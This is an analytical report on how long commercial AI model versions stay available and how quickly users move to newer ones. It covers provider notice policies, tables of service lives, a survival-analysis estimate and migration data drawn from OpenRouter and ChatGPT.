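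In April 2025, Ted Sanders of OpenAI explained why the company was not yet deprecating o3-mini, although it believed the newer o4-mini was much better (quoted in Willison, 2025). He said OpenAI generally did not want to make developers "swap models every few months", but might withdraw o3-mini once most of them had happily moved off it. A year later, OpenAI announced on a single day that it would withdraw both models.

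Providers retire most models for reasons of capacity or simplicity, which are unrelated to safety. Most retirements therefore don't show whether a model was harmful, unlike the withdrawal of a drug after a safety finding.

### What customers have to do in the time they get

A customer first has to find everywhere its software uses the old model. Anthropic lets customers download their usage records, broken down by model and API key (the credential that identifies a piece of software). The customer then tests the replacement on its own tasks. OpenAI recommends sending representative requests to both models and comparing the answers, speed and cost before switching.

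Switching to a replacement model may require more than changing the model's name in the code. Moving from Gemini 2.5 Pro to its replacement requires changing how software calls external tools and controls how long the model reasons. Newer Claude models reject non-default values for temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Software that set it to get more predictable answers has to rely on instructions in the prompt instead.

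Sometimes the replacement is worse at the customer's task. In the forum thread *Gpt-4o-mini-tts-2025-12-15 still truncates final sentences; 2025-03-20 is being deprecated*, a developer reported that the newer version of an OpenAI speech model often cut off the last sentence. The request still succeeded, so the fault was hard to detect automatically. The developer had stayed with the older version, which OpenAI was about to shut down. Sanders had acknowledged that a new model will inevitably do worse on some uses, particularly where developers have tuned their prompts to the old one.

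Customers who have fine-tuned a model, or trained it further on their own examples, have more to redo when it is withdrawn. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models together with the model they are based on. Microsoft often keeps them running longer. Under its schedule, fine-tuned copies of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o can run until October 2027.

A long notice period also has a drawback, because the best replacement may change before the period ends. OpenAI deprecated GPT-5 on 11 June 2026, before GPT-5.6 existed. By August it was recommending GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement, and by November GPT-6.1 Sol. A customer that had moved promptly would have tested a model that OpenAI no longer recommended. For this reason, Microsoft names an official replacement only 90 to 120 days before retirement.

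If a customer doesn't switch models before the withdrawal date, requests to the old model fail on Anthropic's API. Microsoft automatically upgrades most deployments to the replacement, except those with reserved capacity. Customers can turn this off, in which case the deployment stops working. Failed requests inconvenience a business, but they show an investigator exactly when the old version disappeared.

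### Notice periods and minimum lives

Suppose a provider promises to keep a version for at least M days after release and to give at least N days' notice before retiring it. If t days have passed since release and the provider has announced nothing, the version has at least

max(M − t, N)

days left. Anthropic's promises correspond to an M of about 365 and an N of 60. OpenAI has only an N, of about 182 days for its main models. Microsoft sets the end date itself, so the time left is about 548 − t.

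| Days since release | Anthropic | OpenAI | Microsoft Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 365 | 182 | 548 |
| 180 | 185 | 182 | 368 |
| 330 | 60 | 182 | 218 |
| 480 | 60 | 182 | 68 |

On release day, a researcher planning a nine-month study of a new model version could rely on Anthropic or Microsoft to keep it available throughout, but not on OpenAI. About six months after release, OpenAI's promise becomes stronger than Anthropic's, because Anthropic's guaranteed minimum life is running out while OpenAI's notice period stays the same. If OpenAI gave only 92 days' notice, as it did for GPT-4o's users, its guarantee would be half as long. Google's recent practice gives the researcher almost no basis for planning a study of a new Gemini model.

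These figures also apply only when there is no emergency. OpenAI and Microsoft both reserve the right to withdraw a model faster over safety, security or compliance concerns. That protects users, but outside investigators could lose access soonest to the versions they most need to examine.

Providers can also stop admitting new customers well before they retire a model. Microsoft closes a version to new customers 12 months after launch, and an organisation that opens a new Azure subscription doesn't inherit access from its older ones. Google Cloud blocks new access a month before retirement. In June 2024 OpenAI restricted GPT-4-32k to existing users 11 days after announcing its withdrawal, almost a year before the shutdown. An investigator who takes up a complaint late may therefore be unable to test a version that is still in service.

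## How long does a version stay available?

Main models released since 2024 have typically stayed available on their developers' own platforms for about 16 months, but the time varies widely. OpenAI kept one version of GPT-4 in service for more than three years, while Google plans to retire Gemini 4 Argon after 63 days. Recent Claude models have lasted about 12 to 14 months, close to the minimum that Anthropic promises. These figures measure only availability, and a version may get little use in its last months.

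### Service lives of the main models

The table below counts days from a version's public release to the day its developer's own platform stops serving it. When a developer reroutes requests to a newer model, the count ends that day, even though the old version's name still works. Versions that were still running on 1 December 2026 appear only if they had an announced end date, marked "scheduled". The table omits previews, as well as OpenAI's "pro" models, which end on the same days as the models they are based on.

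The end dates come from the developers' logs. The Claude release dates come from endoflife.date, a community-maintained site that tracks when products lose support, except for the Claude 3.5 Sonnet date, which comes from Epoch AI and is a day earlier. A separate source is useful because Claude 3 Opus came out four days after the date in its identifier, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet five days after. Most OpenAI release dates come from version identifiers. For GPT-4.1 and o3, they match the announcement dates listed by Plushcap, a site that catalogues company blog posts. The Gemini 1.0 and 1.5 dates apply to Google Cloud, and the later Gemini dates to the Gemini API.

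| Version | Released | End of service | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 14 March 2023 | 26 March 2026 | 1,108 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 13 June 2023 | 23 October 2026 | 1,228 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 9 April 2024 | 23 October 2026 | 927 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 13 May 2024 | 23 October 2026 | 893 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 6 August 2024 | 14 January 2027, scheduled | 891 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 20 November 2024 | 14 January 2027, scheduled | 785 |
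| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 23 October 2026 | 675 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 14 January 2027, scheduled | 640 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 11 December 2026, scheduled | 604 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026, scheduled | 491 |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 1 April 2027, scheduled | 504 |
| Claude 2 | 11 July 2023 | 21 July 2025 | 741 |
| Claude 2.1 | 21 November 2023 | 21 July 2025 | 608 |
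| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4 March 2024 | 21 July 2025 | 504 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 March 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 672 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 20 June 2024 | 28 October 2025 | 495 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 22 October 2024 | 28 October 2025 | 371 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 360 |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 389 each |
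| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 365 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 427 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 22 January 2027, scheduled | 424 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro (first version) | 15 February 2024 | 21 April 2025 | 431 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro (second version) | 9 April 2024 | 21 April 2025 | 377 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (first version) | 24 May 2024 | 24 May 2025 | 365 |
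| Gemini 1.5 Pro (second version) | 24 September 2024 | 24 September 2025 | 365 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 June 2025 | 1 December 2026 | 532 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | 15 December 2026, scheduled | 63 |

The plain name `gpt-4` pointed to the longest-lived version, `gpt-4-0613`, when OpenAI shut that version down. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the shortest-lived version, Argon, for a broad audience of developers, businesses, scientists and consumers.

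### Small models, specialised variants and previews

Small models last about as long as main ones. Specialised variants last roughly half as long, and previews less than that.

| Group | Released | Versions counted | Shortest and longest life (days) | Median (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main models | Since January 2024 | 25 | 63 and 927 | 491 |
| Small models | Since January 2024 | 19 | 56 and 1,002 | 491 |
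| Specialised variants | Since June 2025 | 12 | 160 and 401 | 252 |
| Previews | Since January 2025 | 11 | 32 and 307 | 145 |

The small models are the cheaper tiers, such as Claude Haiku, Gemini Flash and OpenAI's mini and nano models. Their median time in service matches that of the main models partly because developers often retire a whole family at once. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano all end on 11 December, after 491 days. Claude 3 Haiku lasted 768 days, longer than any Opus or Sonnet model. Google's recent Flash models have much shorter runs, of 142 days for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 56 days for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

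The specialised variants are all OpenAI's. Most of their start dates come from the version dates in Microsoft's schedule and may be a few days off. OpenAI retired GPT-5.2 Codex after about 190 days, although GPT-5.2 itself is still available.

For chat variants, even these short lifetimes may overstate how long each version lasts, because one name can cover several versions. Microsoft, for example, lists two dated versions of the GPT-5.2 chat model. OpenAI introduced the name `chat-latest`, which follows a model used in ChatGPT, on 28 May 2026. It changed the model behind the name on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October, so the first three versions lasted 27, 43 and 62 days. OpenAI's changelog gives no dated identifiers for these versions, so someone investigating a complaint from a ChatGPT user may have had only a few weeks to test the version involved.

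The preview group covers general-purpose text models with a recorded end date, except those Google called experimental. GPT-4.5 never left preview. Thompson, who keeps a chronology of OpenAI's models, dates its release to 27 February 2025, and OpenAI shut it down 137 days later, on 14 July. Gemini 3 Pro was also a preview for all of its 111 days in service.

The first paid preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro was available for the shortest time in the group. Google released it on 4 April 2025 and redirected its name to a newer version on 6 May. A free experimental model name with the same March date remained available until 26 June, so some developers may have been able to use the older model for longer.

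### Have service lives shortened?

Service lives have shortened at both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's have fallen fairly steadily, from more than 1,100 days for the two GPT-4 versions of 2023 to about 500 for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Anthropic's dropped more abruptly. The five main Claude models released from July 2023 to June 2024 had a median life of 608 days. The next seven, released from October 2024 to November 2025, had a median of 389 days, and all seven lasted between 360 and 427 days.

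A one-year minimum explains much of Anthropic's recent pattern. A model lasts 365 days if its two-month notice period ends on the first anniversary of its release, as Opus 4.1's does, or about 425 days if the notice period starts then, as it does for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Anthropic retired Claude 3.7 Sonnet five days before the first anniversary of its release, but exactly a year after the date in its identifier.

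With this minimum, service lives can stay almost constant while new models arrive faster. They also can't fall much further unless Anthropic changes its promise. The last two service lives in the table are longer than the five before them.

OpenAI's six-month notice rule has a similar effect once a model has been out for a while. As of November, OpenAI had announced no end date for GPT-5.2. If it gave six months' notice on 1 December, the model would last about 537 days, longer than GPT-5 or GPT-5.1, so the decline may have paused.

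Google's service lives first lengthened and then, for some models, became much shorter. In March 2026, Google Cloud still planned to retire Gemini 2.5 Pro after exactly a year, like Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google then postponed the date, and the model lasted 532 days. But Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon, three generally available models released from May 2026 on, have lives of less than five months. The scheduled lives in the table are provisional because end dates can move, as Gemini 2.5 Pro's did.

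### The models missing from a list of retirements

A list of retired models omits those still running, which makes recent releases look shorter-lived than they are. Five of the versions counted above were released in 2026 and retired by 1 December, and they were available for a median of 142 days. No version released in 2026 could have been available for more than 334 days by then, so the list could not yet include any that lasted longer. All 15 Claude models that Anthropic lists with a 2026 release and a minimum retirement date were still active on that date.

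The comparison for OpenAI and Anthropic mostly avoids this problem, because every Opus and Sonnet model released before 2026 has an end date, as does every OpenAI main model up to GPT-5.1. The preview median is more vulnerable. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had no shutdown in Google's log up to mid-October, when it was 236 days old, well above the median of 145 days.

Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They commonly use the Kaplan-Meier estimate, which gives the probability S(t) that a patient, or here a model version, survives beyond age t:

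S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ), multiplied over every age tᵢ up to t at which a version ended.

Here dᵢ is the number of versions that ended at age tᵢ, and nᵢ is the number "at risk", meaning those known to have been in service just before that age. A version still running counts as at risk up to its present age and then drops out of the calculation. This takes into account that the version has lasted at least that long, without requiring a guess about when it will end.

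The table includes eight main models released from May to November 2025. By 1 December 2026, five had ended, at ages 365, 389, 389, 427 and 532 days. Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 were still running, at 372, 383 and 481 days. This example treats their scheduled end dates as unknown for now.

| Age (days) | Versions at risk | Versions ending | Surviving fraction at this step | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
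| 365 | 8 | 1 (Opus 4.1) | 7/8 | 0.875 |
| 389 | 5 | 2 (Opus 4, Sonnet 4) | 3/5 | 0.525 |
| 427 | 3 | 1 (Sonnet 4.5) | 2/3 | 0.350 |
| 532 | 1 | 1 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0/1 | 0 |

All eight versions are at risk of retirement at 365 days, and one is retired. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 drop out of the calculation before the next retirements, at 389 days, because they have not yet been observed at that age. Two of the remaining five versions are retired then, so the estimated probability of surviving beyond 389 days is 7/8 × 3/5 = 0.525. One of the remaining three is retired at 427 days, lowering the estimate to 0.350. GPT-5 drops out at 481 days, leaving only Gemini 2.5 Pro.

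The estimated median life is 427 days, the first age at which S(t) falls to 0.5 or below. The median of the five retired versions alone is 389 days, more than a month shorter. If the three versions still running end on their announced dates, the median of all eight lives will be about 426 days, almost exactly the estimate.

The close match is partly luck, because the sample has only eight versions. The method also assumes that versions still running will last about as long as others that reached the same age. That is doubtful when developers have different policies. Two of the three running versions here are OpenAI's, which tend to last longer than Anthropic's. A larger sample would justify separate estimates for each developer.

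The median life of main models released since 2024 remains 491 days when versions still running are included, provided the scheduled end dates hold. The versions without an end date are all less than a year old, and Argon is the only main model with a life of less than 360 days. The newer versions therefore provide almost no evidence yet of whether a typical life will remain at 16 months.

### The same version on other platforms

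A cloud platform can keep a version available for months after its developer withdraws it, or drop it before the developer does. The table compares the withdrawal dates for the developers' own APIs with the latest dates AWS has announced for Amazon Bedrock and the dates Microsoft plans for Foundry in its June 2026 schedule.

| Version | Developer's own API | Amazon Bedrock | Microsoft Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|
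| Claude 3 Sonnet | 21 July 2025 | 27 November 2026 | Not listed |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19 February 2026 | 13 November 2026 | Not listed |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2026 | 8 January 2027 | 19 October 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 November 2026 | 8 April 2027 | 19 October 2026 |
| o1 | 23 October 2026 | Not listed | 15 July 2026 |
| o3 | 11 December 2026 | Not listed | 16 October 2026 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 January 2027 | Not listed | 14 October 2026 |
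| GPT-5 | 11 December 2026 | Not listed | 6 February 2027 |
| GPT-5.1 | 1 April 2027 | Not listed | 15 May 2027 |
| GPT-5.2 | None announced | Not listed | 12 December 2026 |

Bedrock consistently keeps Claude models available longer than Anthropic does. The largest difference is for Claude 3 Sonnet, which lasted 504 days on Anthropic's API but was due to remain in Bedrock's Canadian region until 998 days after its release. An investigator who missed Anthropic's retirement date could have had another 16 months to test the model on Bedrock.

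That extra time comes with conditions. For models launched before September 2026, AWS closes a version to new customers when its final phase begins, usually six months before service ends, and existing customers may lose access after 15 days without use. The developer can also raise the price during the last months. An investigator would need to have an account already and keep sending requests.

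AWS has a newer policy for models launched since 7 September 2026, which gives them a final phase of either six months or 45 days. GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model on Bedrock, follows OpenAI's own retirement terms, and Bedrock sets no separate minimum life for it.

Microsoft Foundry may retire a model earlier or later than OpenAI does. Microsoft planned to retire o1 on Foundry 100 days before OpenAI, but to keep GPT-5 for 57 days longer. In 2025, the two companies retired some older models on the same day, including GPT-4.5 preview and o1-preview. Microsoft has also shortened the time it plans to keep models on Foundry. Its policy describes a retirement date 18 months after launch, but in its June schedule it allows that long only for main OpenAI models released up to November 2025. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 each get about 12 months.

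Government customers can also have different dates. Microsoft lists GPT-4.1 in Azure Government until 14 October 2027, a year later than in the June schedule for its commercial cloud, though few outside researchers could use that extra year.

The published dates can also conflict. Anthropic states that its retirement dates apply to Claude on Foundry, but Microsoft's June schedule gave Opus 4.1 another 75 days. Both dates have now passed, and anyone who needs to know when Opus 4.1 became unavailable on Foundry would have to look for customers' records of failed requests.

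On Google Cloud, Anthropic's dates apply only to the Claude models that Anthropic manages. Google's own models have usually had close end dates on Google Cloud and the Gemini API. Google ended the second version of Gemini 1.5 Pro on Google Cloud on 24 September 2025 and on the Gemini API five days later. It scheduled Gemini 2.0 Flash to end on both platforms on 1 June 2026.

GitHub removes some models from Copilot long before their developers retire them. It scheduled the removal of Claude Opus 4.5 for 1 September 2026, 281 days after the model's release and almost five months before its scheduled retirement from Anthropic's API. Programmers who used the model only through Copilot lost access to it while outside researchers could still test it.

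### What remains after retirement

Some customers may be able to keep using a version after its public retirement, through dedicated capacity from OpenAI or, on Bedrock, a private arrangement with the model's developer. A company's product could therefore still be answering people's questions with a version that outside investigators can no longer query.

Fine-tuned copies can also stay available on Foundry after the original is retired. Microsoft has postponed the end date for fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o by six months, and it plans to keep those of o4-mini until 16 October 2027, almost a year after OpenAI shut down both the model and its fine-tuned versions. These copies are imperfect substitutes, because fine-tuning changes the weights and may add or remove the behaviour under investigation.

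Anthropic's commitment to preserve model weights, which covers publicly released models according to endoflife.date, makes later testing possible in principle. Its reasons for concern about retirement include risks to safety and to any welfare the models might have. Anthropic hopes to make past models public again but has given no date, so for now it decides who can run a preserved model. Besides the weights, reproducing the behavior described in an old complaint might require the safety classifiers and other software used with the model at the time.

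Outsiders have the most dependable access to open-weight models. On 30 March 2027, AWS plans to remove 26 models from many of Bedrock's regions, including the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Kimi K2 Thinking. People who have downloaded copies can keep running them, but the answers may differ from Bedrock's if Bedrock used different instructions, settings or filters.

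## How quickly do users move to newer versions?

Developers often move to a new version within weeks of its release, especially when it replaces an older one in the same line. In ChatGPT, most people move on the day OpenAI changes the default model. Some traffic stays with old versions for much longer, because cheap models are good enough for many tasks and because software keeps calling a model until someone changes the code. The public data are too incomplete to give a typical figure.

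### What OpenRouter's figures cover

Most of the public evidence comes from OpenRouter, which gives customers access to hundreds of models through one interface. It publishes how many tokens each model handles, counting both prompts and answers.

OpenRouter handles about 2% of the world's AI tokens, according to Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*. In late 2025 it processed just over a trillion tokens a day, while OpenAI's API alone averaged about 8.6 trillion (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025). OpenRouter's figures leave out ChatGPT and requests sent directly to a developer's own API. They also leave out models that people run on their own machines, as *The Misunderstood Small Model Market* points out.

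OpenRouter's customers are unusual too. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) describe them as mainly app developers, many of them start-ups. Programming made up nearly half of recent usage in their data, and role-play about 15%. These customers can also switch models more easily than most, because one account and one interface cover every developer's models. So OpenRouter's figures probably overstate how quickly an average business moves to a new version.

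OpenRouter also takes its token counts from each developer's own tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, so the same text can produce more tokens with one model than with another. Comparing a model with itself over time mostly avoids this problem.

### The weeks after a release

Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, collected daily token counts for 249 models on OpenRouter from 11 January to 11 April 2025 and looked closely at three releases: Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Use of each new model jumped and then settled within a few weeks, although use of Gemini 2.5 Pro kept growing more slowly after the jump. Over the same three months, total use of OpenRouter grew from about 50 billion tokens a day to more than 250 billion.

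Claude 3.7 Sonnet took its users mainly from its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose traffic fell as the new model's rose. Traffic to GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 3.1 showed no obvious change. Demirer and colleagues looked at the 20 days before and after the same release and found that the older model lost almost as much traffic as the newer one gained. They saw a similar shift three months later, when Claude Sonnet 4 took traffic from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though this time the older model kept substantial traffic.

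Other releases took little or no usage from existing models. Use of Gemini 2.0 Flash grew quickly without a matching fall in the use of any model Fradkin compared it with, including the older Gemini 1.5 Flash. In August 2025, xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 took a very large share of OpenRouter's traffic within a week, but use of Claude Sonnet 4, a leading model for programming, continued on its previous trend.

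These comparisons have no control group, so other changes around the release date, such as a large app joining OpenRouter that week, could produce a similar jump. The Claude result is still fairly convincing because on two occasions one model's traffic began to fall just as its successor's began to rise. The absence of a visible effect on rivals is weaker evidence, because on a platform growing fivefold in three months, a rival whose traffic stays level may be missing out on customers it would otherwise have gained.

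Established companies also seem able to move quickly. Demirer and colleagues had daily records of each firm's model use on Microsoft's Azure cloud from July 2023 to June 2025. The share of firms using each of the two most popular existing models had been fairly flat, but it fell immediately and steeply when GPT-4o came out in May 2024. The 2026 version of the study, published by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, uses only OpenRouter data, so the source for the Azure findings is the 2025 working paper.

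### Turnover among the leading models

The ten most-used models on OpenRouter in early December 2025 accounted for about 60% of its tokens. Demirer and colleagues found that the same ten had about 30% in September and about 20% in August. They had none in February because none of them had been released yet.

Looking back from December's top models exaggerates the turnover, since models that are popular now were usually less popular before. A fairer test is to follow the top models at one date forward. Borri and colleagues did this with account data licensed from OpenRouter. The table shows the average share of the top ten models that were still in the top ten some weeks later, over the last 90 days of their data, which end in April 2026.

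| Models ranked by | After 4 weeks | After 8 weeks | After 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 87% | 85% | 80% |
| Tokens | 58% | 37% | 35% |
| Spending | 70% | 50% | 35% |

About two-thirds of the leading models by tokens had dropped out within two months, compared with only about one in seven of the leaders by requests. One likely reason is that a coding agent reading a large program uses far more tokens per request than someone asking a short question, so a few heavy users can change the token ranking while most requests keep going to the same models. The 12-week figures are the least certain because a 90-day window allows very few 12-week comparisons.

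If a model gives dangerous advice in one answer out of 100,000, the risk to users depends more on the number of answers than on their length. Token rankings, the ones most often quoted, may therefore make people's exposure to a version look shorter than it is.

### Following the same users

A model's total traffic can stay level even when its users change completely. Cohort retention measures how many users keep coming back. A cohort is all the users who first used a model in the same month, and its retention is the percentage of them who use the model again in each later month.

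Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), from OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, calculated user retention for leading models in *State of AI*, a study of more than 100 trillion tokens. Most cohorts of new users shrank quickly, but a few early ones lasted. About 40% of people who first used Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, and of those who first used Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using the same model in their fifth month. Both models kept a far smaller share of later cohorts.

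For the May cohort, the fifth month was October, just after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, so two in five of these early users were still sending requests to the older version after its successor came out. Retention counts users regardless of how much they use the model, so some may have already moved most of their work.

Aubakirova and colleagues attribute the lasting cohorts to users who build their software around a new model because it is the first to solve their particular problem. In their most extreme case, GPT-4o mini kept a loyal cohort from its launch month, July 2024, but rapidly lost users from every later cohort. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick had no loyal cohort.

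At least two other explanations are possible. People who adopt a model at launch may be more serious users than those who try it later. Later cohorts also have less time before the successor is released. Someone who started with Claude Sonnet 4 in May had four months before Sonnet 4.5 came out, but someone who started in August had only one or two. Retention in the second month would be lower for the August cohort even if both groups were equally willing to switch.

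Some of the retention curves rise after falling. They can do so because the study counts users as retained in any month when they are active, even if they were absent the month before. Suppose 100 developers first use a model in April and 25 of them use it in June. If five of those 25 stop in July but 12 others from the original 100 return, retention rises from 25% to 32%. The April 2025 cohort of DeepSeek R1 shows a rise like this around its third month. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that these users tried other models and came back, though people with occasional projects would produce the same pattern.

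Borri and colleagues counted an account as retained in a given week if it used the model in that week or any later one, up to the twelfth, so their retention rate cannot rise from week to week. About 5% of accounts were still using a model in the twelfth week after first trying it, and the figure was almost the same for closed and open-weight models.

The 5% is far below the 40% of the best monthly cohorts, partly because it covers all models and requires activity in one particular week. It also includes a lot of casual testing. More than half of the accounts never used the model again within the twelve weeks. Tunguz (2025), reading the charts in *State of AI*, estimated that most models lost 60 to 70% of their users in the first month. Much of this early loss probably comes from people who tried a model and left, so it is weak evidence of how quickly committed users move to a newer version.

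### A half-life for usage

A usage half-life is the number of days from a model's peak traffic until its traffic first falls to half that peak. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) uses a similar measure, defining a model's lifespan as the whole period in which its usage stays at or above half its peak. The half-life covers only the part after the peak. Weekly averages are best for calculating it, because a quiet weekend could otherwise be mistaken for a lasting decline.

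With only two measurements, one can still estimate an average half-life by assuming that traffic falls by a constant percentage each day:

half-life = d × ln 2 ÷ ln(u₀ ÷ u₁),

where u₀ is the traffic at the start, u₁ is the traffic at the end and d is the number of days between them.

Published figures allow a rough calculation for Grok Code Fast 1, the programming model xAI released on 26 August 2025. CodeGPT's *The Rise of Grok Code Fast 1* (2025) reports traffic of 1.23 trillion tokens a week in late October. Aigazine reported a record of about 240 billion tokens a day in early November, equivalent to 1.68 trillion a week. In spring 2026, OpenRouter's page for the model, *xAI*, showed 4.72 billion tokens a week and a withdrawal date of 15 May.

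From 5 November to 15 May is 191 days, so the half-life is at most

191 × 0.693 ÷ ln(1,680 ÷ 4.72) ≈ 23 days.

This half-life is a maximum because the spring figure dates from before the withdrawal, and a shorter interval would give a shorter half-life. Starting from CodeGPT's October figure instead gives a half-life of 25 days. Daily use of the older model first halved after xAI had released a newer one, Grok 4.1 Fast. By then, according to Aigazine, it had fallen to 116 billion tokens, just under half its record.

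This model's traffic peaked after about ten weeks and then halved every three to four weeks on average. It is probably an extreme case. Demirer and colleagues attribute its rapid growth to subsidised prices and partnerships with coding apps, one of which offered it free. Users who come for a free model have little reason to stay if the offer ends. The approaching withdrawal would also have driven some users away.

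Anyone can repeat the calculation for other models with the daily token counts OpenRouter publishes for its 50 most-used models. OpenRouter stops publishing a model's counts when it leaves the top 50, but a formerly leading model will often have fallen below half its peak usage by then.

### Falling share in a growing market

A model can lose half its market share while its traffic grows. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) compares four weeks in spring 2025 with four weeks a year later. DeepSeek's share of tokens fell from 12.5% to 6.3%, but its traffic grew about 5.6-fold, from 865 billion tokens to 4.84 trillion, because the whole market grew 11.1-fold.

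Growth of 11.1 times in a year means that the market doubled about every 105 days. A model with perfectly steady traffic would therefore have lost half its share in 105 days without losing a single request. When traffic is falling as well, the two rates add. If a model's traffic halves every H days and the market doubles every D days, its share halves every

1 ÷ (1/H + 1/D) days.

If this model's usage halves every 60 days (H) and total usage across all models doubles every 105 days (D), the model's market share halves every 38 days. Measuring its half-life by market share would therefore give a figure more than a third too short.

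Many of the most striking reports of decline measure shares of usage rather than total usage. *The ATOM Report* (2026) shows two DeepSeek models, V3 and R1, falling from 75.6% of tokens on OpenRouter in June 2025 to 31.1% in January 2026. These percentages appear to cover only open-weight models, since Demirer and colleagues put DeepSeek's peak at about 20% of all traffic. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that closed models from the four leading US developers had only 23% of OpenRouter's traffic by July 2026, although their usage was still rising.

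Rankings have the same weakness. Gülen (2026) reported in *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* that MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese model, was the most used on OpenRouter in one week of February 2026, with 2.45 trillion tokens. By September it was no longer in the top ten, though a newer MiniMax model was. OpenRouter's total traffic had grown greatly in the meantime, reaching about 250 trillion tokens a month by the summer according to Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, so M2.5 could have dropped out of the top ten without losing much traffic.

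Volume is the more useful measure for studying harm. The number of people a faulty version could affect depends on how much people use that version, and growth in the use of other models does not reduce that number.

### Why some traffic stays

Older versions can keep a good deal of traffic after newer ones appear. OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) for 9 September lists two versions of DeepSeek V4 Flash in the top five, dated 23 April and 31 July. The July version had handled 12.3 trillion tokens and the April version 4.84 trillion, so the older version still had 28% of their combined traffic about 40 days after the newer version's date.

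How quickly users move depends partly on what they use a model for. Demirer and colleagues found that the most popular model for programming changed from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7, then to 4 and 4.5, immediately after each release. People using models for trivia or marketing had not yet moved to the latest version of their favourite model. Programmers may notice straight away when a new model solves more problems, while a product that writes short advertisements may gain little from switching.

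Price also discourages use of the newest and most capable models. Tunguz estimated that from November 2025 to May 2026, about 84% of the tokens processed by OpenRouter's leading models went to models scoring more than 10% below the best available. He also cites business spending data from the company Ramp, in which Claude Fable 5 accounted for only 6% of Anthropic's tokens a month after its launch. Fable was a new and expensive tier, so Anthropic's other customers may have been using the latest Sonnet or Opus rather than outdated versions.

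Companies also tend to concentrate on one model. On Azure, more than 75% of firms used a single model in a given month in mid-2023. By mid-2025 that share had fallen to slightly over half, but most firms that used several models still sent more than 90% of their traffic to one of them. Demirer and colleagues interpret the remaining traffic as experimentation. Similarly, only 36% of applications on OpenRouter used two or more models in the latest month Borri and colleagues examined.

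A firm can rely on one model each month and still replace it several times a year, so concentrated use does not by itself show loyalty. It does suggest that firms move most of their traffic at once, after testing, and that a version's use within one company may end abruptly.

Scientists keep using models for much longer. Trišović traced 62 models through about 108,000 papers that cited them, and counted a paper only if its authors had used the model to produce their results. Use peaked after about four years for models released in 2019 and after about a year and a half for those released in 2023. With each later release year, the time to the peak was 27% shorter and the lifespan was 23% shorter. At that rate, a model's lifespan is less than half that of a model released three years earlier (0.77³ ≈ 0.46).

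The scientific figures are less precise than the traffic data. Trišović estimated lifespans by fitting curves to annual counts. Papers also come out months or years after the work they describe, so some of the apparent use may have ended long before publication. The sample also leaves out models whose use was still rising, which may include some of the longest-lived. Still, the downward trend was only slightly weaker when Trišović restricted the sample to models with longer records.

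### ChatGPT users and the default model

Most people who use ChatGPT never choose a version. GPT-5's release in August 2025 changed the default. Within three days, the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day rose from less than 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus plan subscribers who did so rose from 7% to 24%, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (quoted in Willison, 2025).

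The same release ended most people's use of GPT-4o. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT, then brought it back after protests, but only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI said that by 29 January 2026, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day and the vast majority of usage had shifted to GPT-5.2, which it had released seven weeks earlier.

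The 0.1% figure understates how many people wanted to keep using GPT-4o, because free users could not select it. If, for example, 5% of ChatGPT's users were paying subscribers, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers. Even subscribers had to select the older model themselves, since it was no longer the default.

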